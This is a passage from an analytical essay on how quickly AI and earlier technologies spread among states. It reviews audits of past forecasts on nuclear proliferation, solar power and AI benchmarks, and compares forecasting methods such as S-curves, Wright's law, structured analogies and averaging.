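In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They point to electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners began by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came only after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor, which required new buildings, new routines and differently trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, because users there must gather experience and satisfy regulators. Mistakes have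 such consequences in much of what governments do, including policing, taxation, medicine and war.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power towards the states that spread them most widely through their economies, which are often not the states that invented them. In his view, the most important factor is institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them with researchers. He attributes the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century to its many mechanical engineers, who carried new machine tools from one industry to another when other countries led in much of the science. If he is right, a state with one excellent AI laboratory but few competent technicians in its ministries will use AI for only a narrow range of tasks.

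Officials make the same argument about armed forces. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that AI's military impact depends mainly on how militaries assimilate the technology, not on the technology itself. He compared an unprepared military to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells AI and benefits from the view that its customers are the bottleneck. But many of the people they interviewed also called adoption the decisive factor, and the history of aircraft carriers supports Danzig's view.

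The cross-country data also support this side. Intensity of use did not converge along with arrival dates, as it should have if cheap equipment and general knowledge of a technology were enough.

### The case for fast spread

Those who expect AI to spread fast can reply that electricity and telephones needed new wires to every building, while AI reaches people through existing phones, computers and networks. WIPO says these allow people worldwide to access innovations almost instantly. ChatGPT spread abroad much faster than any technology in the table above. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of its traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and eventually about 20%.

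AI also requires less technical skill of its users. An official in 1960 needed a programmer to use a computer, whereas an official today can type a request in ordinary language. For simple tasks, this weakens Ding's argument, because a ministry can start without many engineers. It weakens the argument less for difficult tasks, where somebody must still know enough to notice a wrong answer.

Rivalry may lead governments to adopt technology faster. Horowitz expects competitive pressure whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, because states will fear either being left behind for good or failing to keep pace. He notes that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments will tend to assume the worst. In an earlier case, the Prussian army worked out how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, all of which were available across Europe,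 and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Governments that fear a rival can approve a budget within weeks, but training staff officers takes longer, and they may buy systems that nobody uses.

AI can help with its own adoption. A language model can write the code that connects it to an old database, translate the manual, draft the new procedures and answer a clerk's questions about them. This has no historical parallel; an electric motor, for example, could not redesign the factory that installed it. If this works well, each improvement in the models also reduces the work of adopting them, and past lags become a poor guide. There is little evidence yet of how much this shortens adoption in governments. It would probably help least where the delay comes from laws, trade unions or ministers who disagree, because adoption then depends on getting permission.

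### What the two sides dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from describing different events. WIPO's "almost instantly" refers to having access to a technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor's decades refer to its effects on the economy, so both could be right. Danzig's remark is about military effectiveness, so a count of armies with AI contracts could not refute it.

Clearer definitions would not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. The dispute over spread is about how long a state takes to go from first using AI to using it routinely across many offices. On the fast view, most of the states whose ministries first ran a language model in 2025 should have AI in daily use across the civil service by the early 2030s. On the slow view, only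 a few should, and the rest would still be using it mainly for drafting and translation.

The two sides should also disagree about latecomers. If AI eases its own adoption, a state that starts in 2029 with better models should move from first trial to routine use much faster than one that started in 2024. If laws, budgets and training set the pace, the later state should take nearly as long. A shorter delay would not by itself prove that AI eases its own adoption, because latecomers can also copy earlier adopters' procedures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing ministries that start in the same year and can copy the same foreign examples, but use models of different quality.

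## Audits of past forecasts: whether errors lean towards too slow

History and theory both give reasons to expect errors in either direction. Finding out which is more common requires scoring a large set of old forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. Few researchers have done this. Most of them scored forecasts of whether a technology would exist at all, and hardly any scored forecasts of which states would have it.

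### Four audits of technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of that list. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues assembled a set of forecasts for the American Defense Department and scored them in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). One of those colleagues, Carie Mullins, enlarged the study in 2012. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scores forecasts made ten or more years ahead, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

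Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked at what writers in the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an American intelligence officer. The table compares the four audits. The success rates for Fye and colleagues are taken from Kott and Perconti.

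| Audit | Forecasts scored | Scorers | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | A panel of technologists and futurists | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Analysts at a consulting firm | The event came close enough to the forecast year, within 30% of the time forecast | 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
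| Mullins | 435, from documents of 1964 to 2000 | Analysts at the same firm | The same, or within the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made between 1991 and 2000 | Ten senior US Army scientists | A tested, saleable or fielded system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds only if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti set no earliest date, so a forecast that armies would have a weapon by 2020 gets full marks even if they had it in 2005. Their list includes a statement from a 1996 report that a cruise missile will be stealthy, although the American air force had already had a stealthy cruise missile for several years.

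This is why Muehlhauser wants every set of forecasts compared with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time. Without one, nobody can tell a good forecaster from someone who picked easy questions. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned her study, didn't find this baseline convincing. Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing is also too strong. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, and her test found only that they weren't significantly worse than guesses.

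I trust the differences within each audit more than the overall rates. In Kott and Perconti's audit, forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. According to their summary of Albright's results, about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trend.

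That is mildly encouraging for forecasting what AI will be able to do, but less helpful for forecasting who will have it, because Hartree and Aiken understood what computers could do and still badly misjudged how many people would want one.

### Which way the errors lean

Fye et al. and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. On these findings alone, the common remark that technology always arrives sooner than experts expect would be false.

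But that comparison leaves out every event that had not happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, 236 had come true, on average about a year sooner than forecast, and the other 187 had not come true when her team checked. The omission makes a large difference for her 58 expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from a single RAND study of 1964. Nineteen of them came true, on average six years earlier than the experts had said, which taken alone would suggest that the experts were too cautious. But the other 39 still had not come true more than fifty years after the study, which suggests that on those the experts were too optimistic.

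Only 128 of the 435 forecasts in Mullins's sample concerned technology, so an unfulfilled forecast doesn't necessarily mean that a technology arrived later than expected. A forecast of economic growth, for example, can fail because growth was faster than expected. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list is clearer evidence because all 100 items were innovations. More than half of them had not appeared by 2000, so Kahn and Wiener mostly erred by expecting too much too soon.

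Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology that arrives early counts as a success, so nearly every failure must be one that arrived late or never. The exceptions are a few forecasts that something would *not* exist, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms.

These audits are also biased in the other direction, because none of them counts technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since a country can be surprised by a weapon that its forecasters never mentioned. Such a surprise is the most extreme kind of "too slow" error, but it leaves no forecast to score. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) have since recommended that NATO use long-range forecasts to guide research spending. Their evidence supports using forecasts to choose promising projects, but it gives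 little indication of how often NATO should expect to be surprised.

So these audits don't show that forecasters in general lean towards "too slow". They don't rule it out either, because nobody knows how many unforeseen technologies to add to the count.

All four also concern when a technology arrives more than how it spreads. An exception in the wider literature is TechCast, a project that forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that TechCast's own validation studies found average errors of one to three years for forecasts made ten years ahead. Those studies apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30%, so the true errors could be larger.

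### Forecasts of new nuclear states

One audit does concern spread among states. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997, using outcomes up to 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, would declare itself a nuclear power and conduct at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years.

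Five of the 42 candidates on the two lists acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, fewer than the forecasters had expected. The five are India, counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea, each counted twice because they were on both lists. The shortfall agrees with Yusuf's survey of Cold War estimates. It is better evidence of a general lean towards predicting too much spread, because the researchers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

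The forecasters were much better at predicting which states would go nuclear than how many would. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, the 25-year forecasts by nuclear specialists score 0.97 on a measure of ranking. This means that when a state that declared itself nuclear is paired with one that didn't, the specialists gave the first a higher chance of going nuclear about 97% of the time. Forecasters without that background scored 0.89.

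Those who also answered questions about borders in 1997 instead underestimated how often borders would change or regions would secede, although the error was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. People who simply expected too much change would have overestimated these too.

The evidence is thin, though. Only three countries changed status, and only four forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a state had a 4% chance had to say zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The result also depended on one decision by Iran, the only country whose outcome Tetlock and colleagues judged could quite plausibly have gone the other way. If Iran had tested a nuclear weapon before 2013, the share of candidates that went nuclear would have risen from 12% to 17%.

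### Solar power

The best-known series of forecasts that were too slow is for solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with projections decades ahead. The next table shows the main scenario from three editions.

| Edition | Solar capacity projected | When the world reached it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
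| 2009 | 244 gigawatts in 2030 | 2016 | 14 years too late |
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts in 2024 | Early 2015 | 9 years too late |
| 2012 | Just over 600 gigawatts in 2035 | 2019 or 2020 | 15 or 16 years too late |

The mistake lay in how much new capacity the agency expected each year. The world had 67 gigawatts at the end of 2011. To reach 600 by the end of 2035, it needed to add about

(600 − 67) / 24 ≈ 22 gigawatts a year.

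But the solar industry had added nearly 30 gigawatts in 2011 alone, so the 2012 edition implied that it would install less in an average year over the next quarter of a century than it had in 2011. Annual installations instead roughly quadrupled by 2019.

The agency's defence is that these were scenarios, not forecasts. They showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and many governments were planning to cut solar subsidies. This defence is reasonable for any single edition but weaker for the whole series, because each edition started from a higher level than the last and again assumed that yearly installations would hardly grow. By then, buyers were responding to falling prices as well as to subsidies. More sales made panels cheaper, which led to more sales, and a scenario with flat sales omits this feedback.

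In 2009 Greenpeace, which campaigned for solar power, projected a much higher figure of 921 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in about 2022, so even a solar campaigner's projection was about eight years too late.

The nuclear forecasts of the 1970s were far too high, so forecasts of solar power are not typical of energy forecasts.

### Forecasts about AI

In the last few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would perform in June 2022. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On an exam covering many subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But forecasters overestimated progress in making image recognition resist deliberate tampering, where they predicted 70.4% and the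 result was 66.6%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, spent four months debating threats to humanity, including AI, but neither group changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions that had come due by 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

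The institute's newer surveys suggest that the error has continued. In 2026 it reported that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. On one hard coding test, the median forecast was a score of 14%, but AI systems reached 33%.

Longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but researchers have revised them a great deal. Sarma and colleagues compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. We don't know whether the newer dates are right, but a forecast that moves so far in one year can't have deserved much confidence.

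Other forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In a later review of their own predictions, the forecasters found that progress was at about 65% of the pace they had described, and they afterwards raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, what the scenario fitted into just under eight months takes a year. That is a fairly small error for such a bold forecast, although the forecasters were grading their own work.

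In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. These are only famous anecdotes, but Hinton's shows that a forecaster can be partly right about a capability and badly wrong about its effects.

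Nearly all these scored forecasts concern what the best system can do, and none concern how many governments would be using AI by a given date. If the leaders improve faster than forecast, other states will probably reach a given level sooner than forecast too, because they will start from a more advanced point on the same path. But the scores don't show whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate how far other states lag behind the leaders, and they provide even less evidence about how soon a tax office will change its procedures.

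### Why forecasters err

The audits give at least some evidence about five causes of error that lie in the forecaster rather than in the technology or in politics.

The clearest cause of forecasts that are too slow is extending a straight line from the slow start of an S-curve. The IEA did roughly this when it assumed that yearly solar installations would stay flat. Assuming exponential growth instead can produce overestimates, as it did in the electricity forecasts of the early 1970s.

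Anchoring, or sticking too close to a number one already has, might explain why the IEA kept raising its solar figures by too little, much as the CIA kept repeating its date for the Soviet bomb. Repeating an official figure is also safe, since nobody has to explain a change. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who made the best-known long-range forecasts had ever checked them afterwards, so they had little reason to change their numbers.

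Tetlock and colleagues describe a related problem with long periods. If an event has probability *f* in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

A state with a 10% chance of getting a weapon in each five-year period has a 41% chance of getting one over 25 years. Someone who adds the five chances together will say 50%, while someone who anchors on the five-year figure may say 10% or 15%. Bad arithmetic can therefore make a forecast too high or too low, but the largest errors come from anchoring and are too low.

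The evidence that professional interest biases forecasts is weak. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, because the danger makes their work important, but the specialists exaggerated less than other forecasters did. Greenpeace had an interest in exaggerating the growth of solar power and still predicted too little. People at AI companies may gain from predicting fast progress, and people whose skills AI threatens may prefer to predict slow progress, but nobody seems to have scored the two groups' forecasts separately.

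Vague questions hide errors more than they cause them. Mullins's analysts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation to score 41% of her forecasts. One forecast, from 1964, was that armies would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in use since 1942. The analysts assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast, and they were probably right. A stricter scorer could have recorded the predicted date as 42 years too late.

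The remaining cause, which the atomic bomb and the aeroplane suggest most strongly, is that people who have built something judge its difficulty by how hard it was for them. None of these audits can test this, because none records whether the forecaster had built the technology. The nineteen expert forecasts that came true six years early are what we would expect if experts overrate difficulty, but the 39 that never came true are evidence against that. To test it properly, a researcher would ask engineers who built the first version of something, and equally well-informed people who didn't, the same dated question about when others will follow. AI companies release new models often enough that a researcher could do this within a year or two.

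## Back-tests: which forecasting methods predict spread better

A back-test gives a forecasting method only the data available at some past date and compares its predictions with what followed. Nobody seems to have run one on a large set of technologies that spread among states, but researchers have back-tested methods on consumer products, production costs and political events. Some of these methods might have prevented errors that forecasters made about the bomb, the computer or the drone.

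A back-test can make a method look better than it is if its designer tries many versions and reports only the one that worked. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, finds selective use of data and overfitting in energy forecasting. Overfitting means matching a formula so closely to past data that it reproduces their random variation. Both problems are worse when there are few cases, as is usual when the cases are states.

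### A constant rate

The simplest method is to assume that a technology will keep spreading at its past rate. If *n* states have acquired it in *T* years, the expected number of newcomers in the next *h* years is

(n / T) × h.

When Kennedy gave his warning in March 1963, four states had the bomb, 17.7 years after the first American test. At that rate of 0.23 states a year, about two more would get it in the next decade. China and Israel did, so this forecast would have been right, whereas McNamara had named eight candidates. Counting only the three states that followed the United States lowers the forecast from 2.3 to 1.7, which still rounds to two.

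The same rate also shows how unlikely eight newcomers were. If states acquire a weapon independently at a constant rate, and we expect λ of them in a decade, the chance of exactly *k* is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 2.3, the chance of eight or more cases is about 1 in 400. The real chance was higher, because a rate estimated from four cases could easily be wrong. Even so, anyone expecting eight needed a good reason to think the pace was about to quadruple.

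The constant rate probably did well because it reflected what governments had chosen to do. States such as Canada, which could have built the bomb but chose not to, kept the rate low, while a list of technically able countries would include them. But this is only one case, and anyone running the back-test today already knows the outcome. The same method would have done worse in late 1952, just after Britain's first test, when three states had the bomb 7.2 years after the first American test. It would have forecast about four more in the next ten years, but only France followed.

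The method also fails over longer periods if the pace changes. Extending the March 1963 rate to the end of 2026 gives 14 more nuclear states, but only six have built a bomb since then. In April 2020, Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* counted eight new nuclear states in 74.8 years, or one every 9.3 years. It compared a constant rate with one that changed steadily, and gave the constant rate a 79% chance of being the better description. Combining the two, it estimated a 40% chance of another nuclear state by 2025.

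No new nuclear state appeared, which is hardly evidence against a 40% forecast. But twenty years have now passed since North Korea's first test, and if a new nuclear state emerged every 9.3 years on average, there would be only a 12% chance of a gap that long. The spread may well have slowed, but eight events are too few to be sure.

Armed drones, by contrast, spread faster than their earlier rate implied. A forecast for the end of 2024 based on the rate from 2010 to 2019 would have been 20 states too low. Using only recent years helps when adoption is speeding up. At the end of 2021, 26 states had armed drones. The average rate since 2010 implied 32 by the end of 2024, the rate of the previous two years implied about 40, and the actual number was 45. But a two-year rate depends on very few purchases, and the forecast could be far too high if one large exporter left the market.

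In 1945 a base rate was no help in forecasting the bomb's spread. The rate was zero, because only a few weeks had passed and no second state had had time to build a bomb. A forecaster had to look at other technologies. Germany, for example, commissioned its first modern battleship about three years after Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. Adding three years to 1945 gives 1948, which is far closer to the actual date than most of Groves's forecasts, but a forecaster had no obvious reason to choose battleships.

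### Fitting an S-curve

A forecaster who expects adoption to speed up and then level off can fit an S-curve to the counts so far. The most common one is the logistic curve,

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))),

where N(t) is the number of adopters at time *t*, K is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed of growth and t0 is the date when half of the eventual adopters have adopted.

Suppose 5, 9 and 16 states have some technology in years 0, 2 and 4. The table shows two curves fitted to these counts. One assumes that nearly every state will eventually adopt the technology, and has a growth rate of about 0.31. The other levels off at 40 states and has a growth rate of about 0.39.

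| Year | States counted | Curve with a ceiling of 190 | Curve with a ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | | 28 | 23 |
| 10 | | 70 | 35 |
| 20 | | 176 | 40 |

Both curves fit every count to within a third of a state, which is less than the error from overlooking a single adopter. Yet one curve's forecast for year 10 is twice the other's.

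The reason is that the early part of a logistic curve is almost exponential. While N is far below K,

N(t) ≈ K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(r × t).

Early counts can determine r and the product K × e^(−r × t0), but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same early counts. In the example, the midpoint is about year 12 with the higher ceiling and year 5 with the lower one.

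Another popular curve is the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some adopters act alone and others imitate earlier adopters:

dN/dt = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N).

Here *m* is the ceiling, *p* measures how readily states adopt on their own, and *q* measures how strongly they respond to the share that has already adopted. With a ceiling of 100 states, *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4, adoption starts at two states a year. Once 50 states have adopted, the rate is 11 a year, ten of them through imitation. If *p* is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve.

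Imitation plausibly describes rivalry between states, but a fitted *q* can also reflect other causes. A Bass model fitted to armed drones would attribute much of the growth since 2020 to imitation, although a new seller, Turkey, supplied many of the buyers. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews versions of the model that add prices, successive generations of a product or random variation. These would describe such a market more realistically but have more quantities to estimate.

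Adding detail to a diffusion curve does not usually improve its forecasts. Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the research and concluded that no single model is best for every technology and that simpler ones tend to forecast better. They also found it hard to improve on a forecast with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data. Their later review, *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (2006), argued that an S-curve should be more accurate than a time-series method that extends a straight line. Meade, in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, counts 29 possible models and warns that the one that fits past data best does not necessarily forecast best. He considers forecasts made before the midpoint of the curve highly uncertain.

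This is a reason for caution about the Gompertz curve (another S-curve) that Occhini and colleagues fitted to the number of people whose language a conversational AI model covers. The curve accounts for 87% of the variation in their data from 2020 to 2024, but a close fit to five years of data is very weak evidence of where the curve will level off.

S-curves can forecast well late in a technology's spread. In *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011) fitted S-curves to the share of people with broadband in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and compared the forecasts with later data. Forecasts 30 months ahead had an average error of 10.9% with a logistic curve and 5.2% with a Gompertz curve. At 24 months the logistic curve was more accurate, with an error of 2.7% compared with 7.2% for the Gompertz curve.

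Christodoulos and colleagues then took the ceiling from each curve but used the most recent growth to set the path towards it. This lowered the logistic forecast's 30-month error to 2.0% and improved every other forecast they tested. But they made these forecasts with nearly ten years of data, when growth was already slowing. A government trying to predict how many states will adopt a new technology usually has to decide much earlier.

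### Ceilings that come out too low

At that earlier stage, fitted ceilings tend to be too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that a fitted ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. They refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later data came in. Each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by roughly 5% and lowered the estimate for imitation by roughly 10%. So the model kept forecasting that growth was about to stop.

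They also simulated adoption that followed the Bass model exactly, so they knew the true ceiling. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the standard fitting method could put the ceiling 20% too low and imitation 30% too high, because the data contain too little information to estimate that many quantities. Making the model more flexible made the problem worse.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that estimates of an S-curve's ceiling can still be too low when 30% of the curve is already visible. He devised a correction that simulates how far the usual method would miss and adjusts the ceiling accordingly. He also collected 120 growth histories and found that they rise and level off asymmetrically. Forecasts that used this shared pattern did well in back-tests, and their stated ranges were about the right width.

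But those ranges are very wide, even for solar power, which has decades of data. His median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. He also kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve. That makes sense for studying the curve's shape, but it excludes technologies that governments abandoned early, so his results may be too optimistic for a technology whose success is still in doubt.

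A forecaster with three or four early counts should therefore choose the ceiling using other evidence, such as who could afford the technology and which governments want it. This can also fail badly, as it did when forecasters in the 1960s treated every state able to build a bomb as a future nuclear power. It is safer to use several ceilings and give each a probability. If ceilings of 40 and 190 are equally likely in the invented case, the average forecast for year 10 is 52 states, but the forecaster should report that they expect a number near either 35 or 70.

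### Falling costs

Hartree judged the demand for computers by the first machines. To avoid his mistake, a forecaster needs a way to estimate what later versions will cost.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer unrelated to Wilbur and Orville, proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time total output doubles. Wright's law is usually written as

C = B × x^(−w),

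where C is the cost of one unit, *x* is the number of units ever made, B is the cost of the first unit and *w* measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, and after five doublings it is a third of what it was. The main alternative, a general form of Moore's law, is that cost falls by a fixed share every year regardless of output.

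*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for many starting years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The paper dropped one of the six laws because it clearly overfitted, matching past data well but then making large forecast errors.

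The two leading laws did about equally well because output usually grows exponentially. If total output grows at a rate *g* and cost falls at a rate *m*, both laws describe the same path, with

w = m / g.

Forecast errors depended much more on each technology's own history than on the choice of law. Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. Averaging the two laws' forecasts would therefore help very little.

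Cost forecasts get worse with time at a fairly predictable rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat cost as a steady downward trend with random shocks each year, and tested this on 53 technologies. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent, σ² is their variance on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster estimates the trend from *n* years of data. The variance of the error *h* years ahead is then

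σ² × (h + h²/n).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With ten years of data, a 20-year forecast has three times the variance of a 10-year one. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

As an example, Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They stress that these ranges show the typical error, so the true cost could fall outside them fairly often.

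In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied methods of this kind to solar, wind, batteries and devices that make hydrogen. The methods had been back-tested on more than 50 technologies. They point out that most earlier energy models had forecast too little renewable power at too high a cost. But their cost forecasts depend on how much of each technology people install. The back-tests are therefore much stronger evidence that the method can forecast cost than that it can forecast spread.

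Forecasters of spread have to work out cost and adoption together, because adoption can lower cost, and lower cost can bring more adoption. Suppose a drone maker has built ten systems for its own government and charges $10 million, which ten foreign states can afford. Once each has bought one, total output has doubled to 20. If cost falls by 20% per doubling and the maker passes on the saving, the price drops to $8 million. If 20 more states can afford that and each buys one, output doubles again and the price falls to $6.4 million. A forecaster who kept the price at $10 million would have expected only ten foreign buyers. The International Energy Agency left this feedback out of its solar scenarios. No published back-test seems to have checked such a calculation against the number of states that adopted a technology.

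Forecasters can also apply Wright's law where it doesn't hold, as with nuclear power stations, whose costs rose. The technologies in these tests all had at least ten years of cost and output data, so the tests leave out products that failed early. Forecasters who use models also aren't always better prepared for falling costs than experts are. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) includes a test on six energy technologies in which experts and models both predicted slower cost falls than occurred.

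### Structured comparison with past cases

When there are no counts or price trend yet, forecasters can still use evidence from other technologies. They can start with a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes provide the starting estimate for a new one. This should help most against mirror-imaging, because the forecaster starts from how long followers actually took before considering how hard the work was for the first developer.

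The best direct test of structured comparison concerns conflicts. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave experts descriptions of eight real disputes and asked them to choose the outcome from a list. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random guesses. Others first listed similar past disputes, rated how similar each was and recorded how it had ended. Green and Armstrong then used a fixed rule to turn these answers into forecasts, 46% of which were right. When experts thought of at least two similar disputes and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of the forecasts were right.

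Eight disputes are a small sample, and predicting how a dispute will end is a different task from estimating how many states will buy a technology. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) came closer to testing forecasts of timing, by comparing methods for predicting the cost and duration of real projects. Basing the prediction on the results of similar completed projects worked best for both. A state's effort to acquire a technology is partly a project of this kind, but project managers have many more completed cases to draw on.

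Companies forecast sales of a product they haven't launched by estimating the Bass model's *p* and *q* from an earlier product and applying them to the new one. Albers notes that they must decide which product, or which weighted set of products, is the best match. That choice can determine the forecast. By Comin and Mestieri's averages, a forecast for the internet based only on the telephone would have been 43 years too late.

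A country's own history may give a better starting point for forecasting the order of adoption. Meade describes a method he and Islam developed in 2003 that uses when countries adopted one technology to forecast when they will adopt another. In an example with fax machines and mobile telephones, they estimated the chance of adoption separately for countries that had adopted the first technology early and those that had adopted it late. The stable rankings that Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found suggest that this method could work for other technologies. However, it would not have shown that mobile telephones would spread so much faster than earlier technologies.

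*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* argues that formal models should be at the core of such forecasts because unstructured judgement is less reliable. It also points out that forecasting involves several different tasks, so one method is unlikely to do them all well. For instance, a regional expert may know which governments want armed drones, but an adoption curve is a better guide to how quickly purchases can rise from ten to forty.

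### Averaging many forecasters

Averaging has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose several people give probabilities for an event, and we score each by the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three people give an event chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and it happens. The squared error of their average forecast is 0.25, which is their average squared error (0.277) minus the variance of their forecasts (0.027). The error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average error, and the more they disagree, the larger the improvement. The average forecast can still be worse than the best individual forecast, and averaging doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

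The forecasts of the Soviet bomb show both effects. Nine people or groups in the earlier table gave usable dates. If we take one forecast from each, using the midpoint of any range and the earliest date Compton allowed, the median is about January 1952. That was more than two years too late, though much better than Groves's forecast of 15 to 20 years. Averaging would have reduced the influence of the most extreme forecaster, but it couldn't have corrected a belief in Soviet slowness that most of the others shared. The forecasts were also made in different years between 1945 and 1948, so nobody could have combined them all in 1945.

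### Training and selecting forecasters

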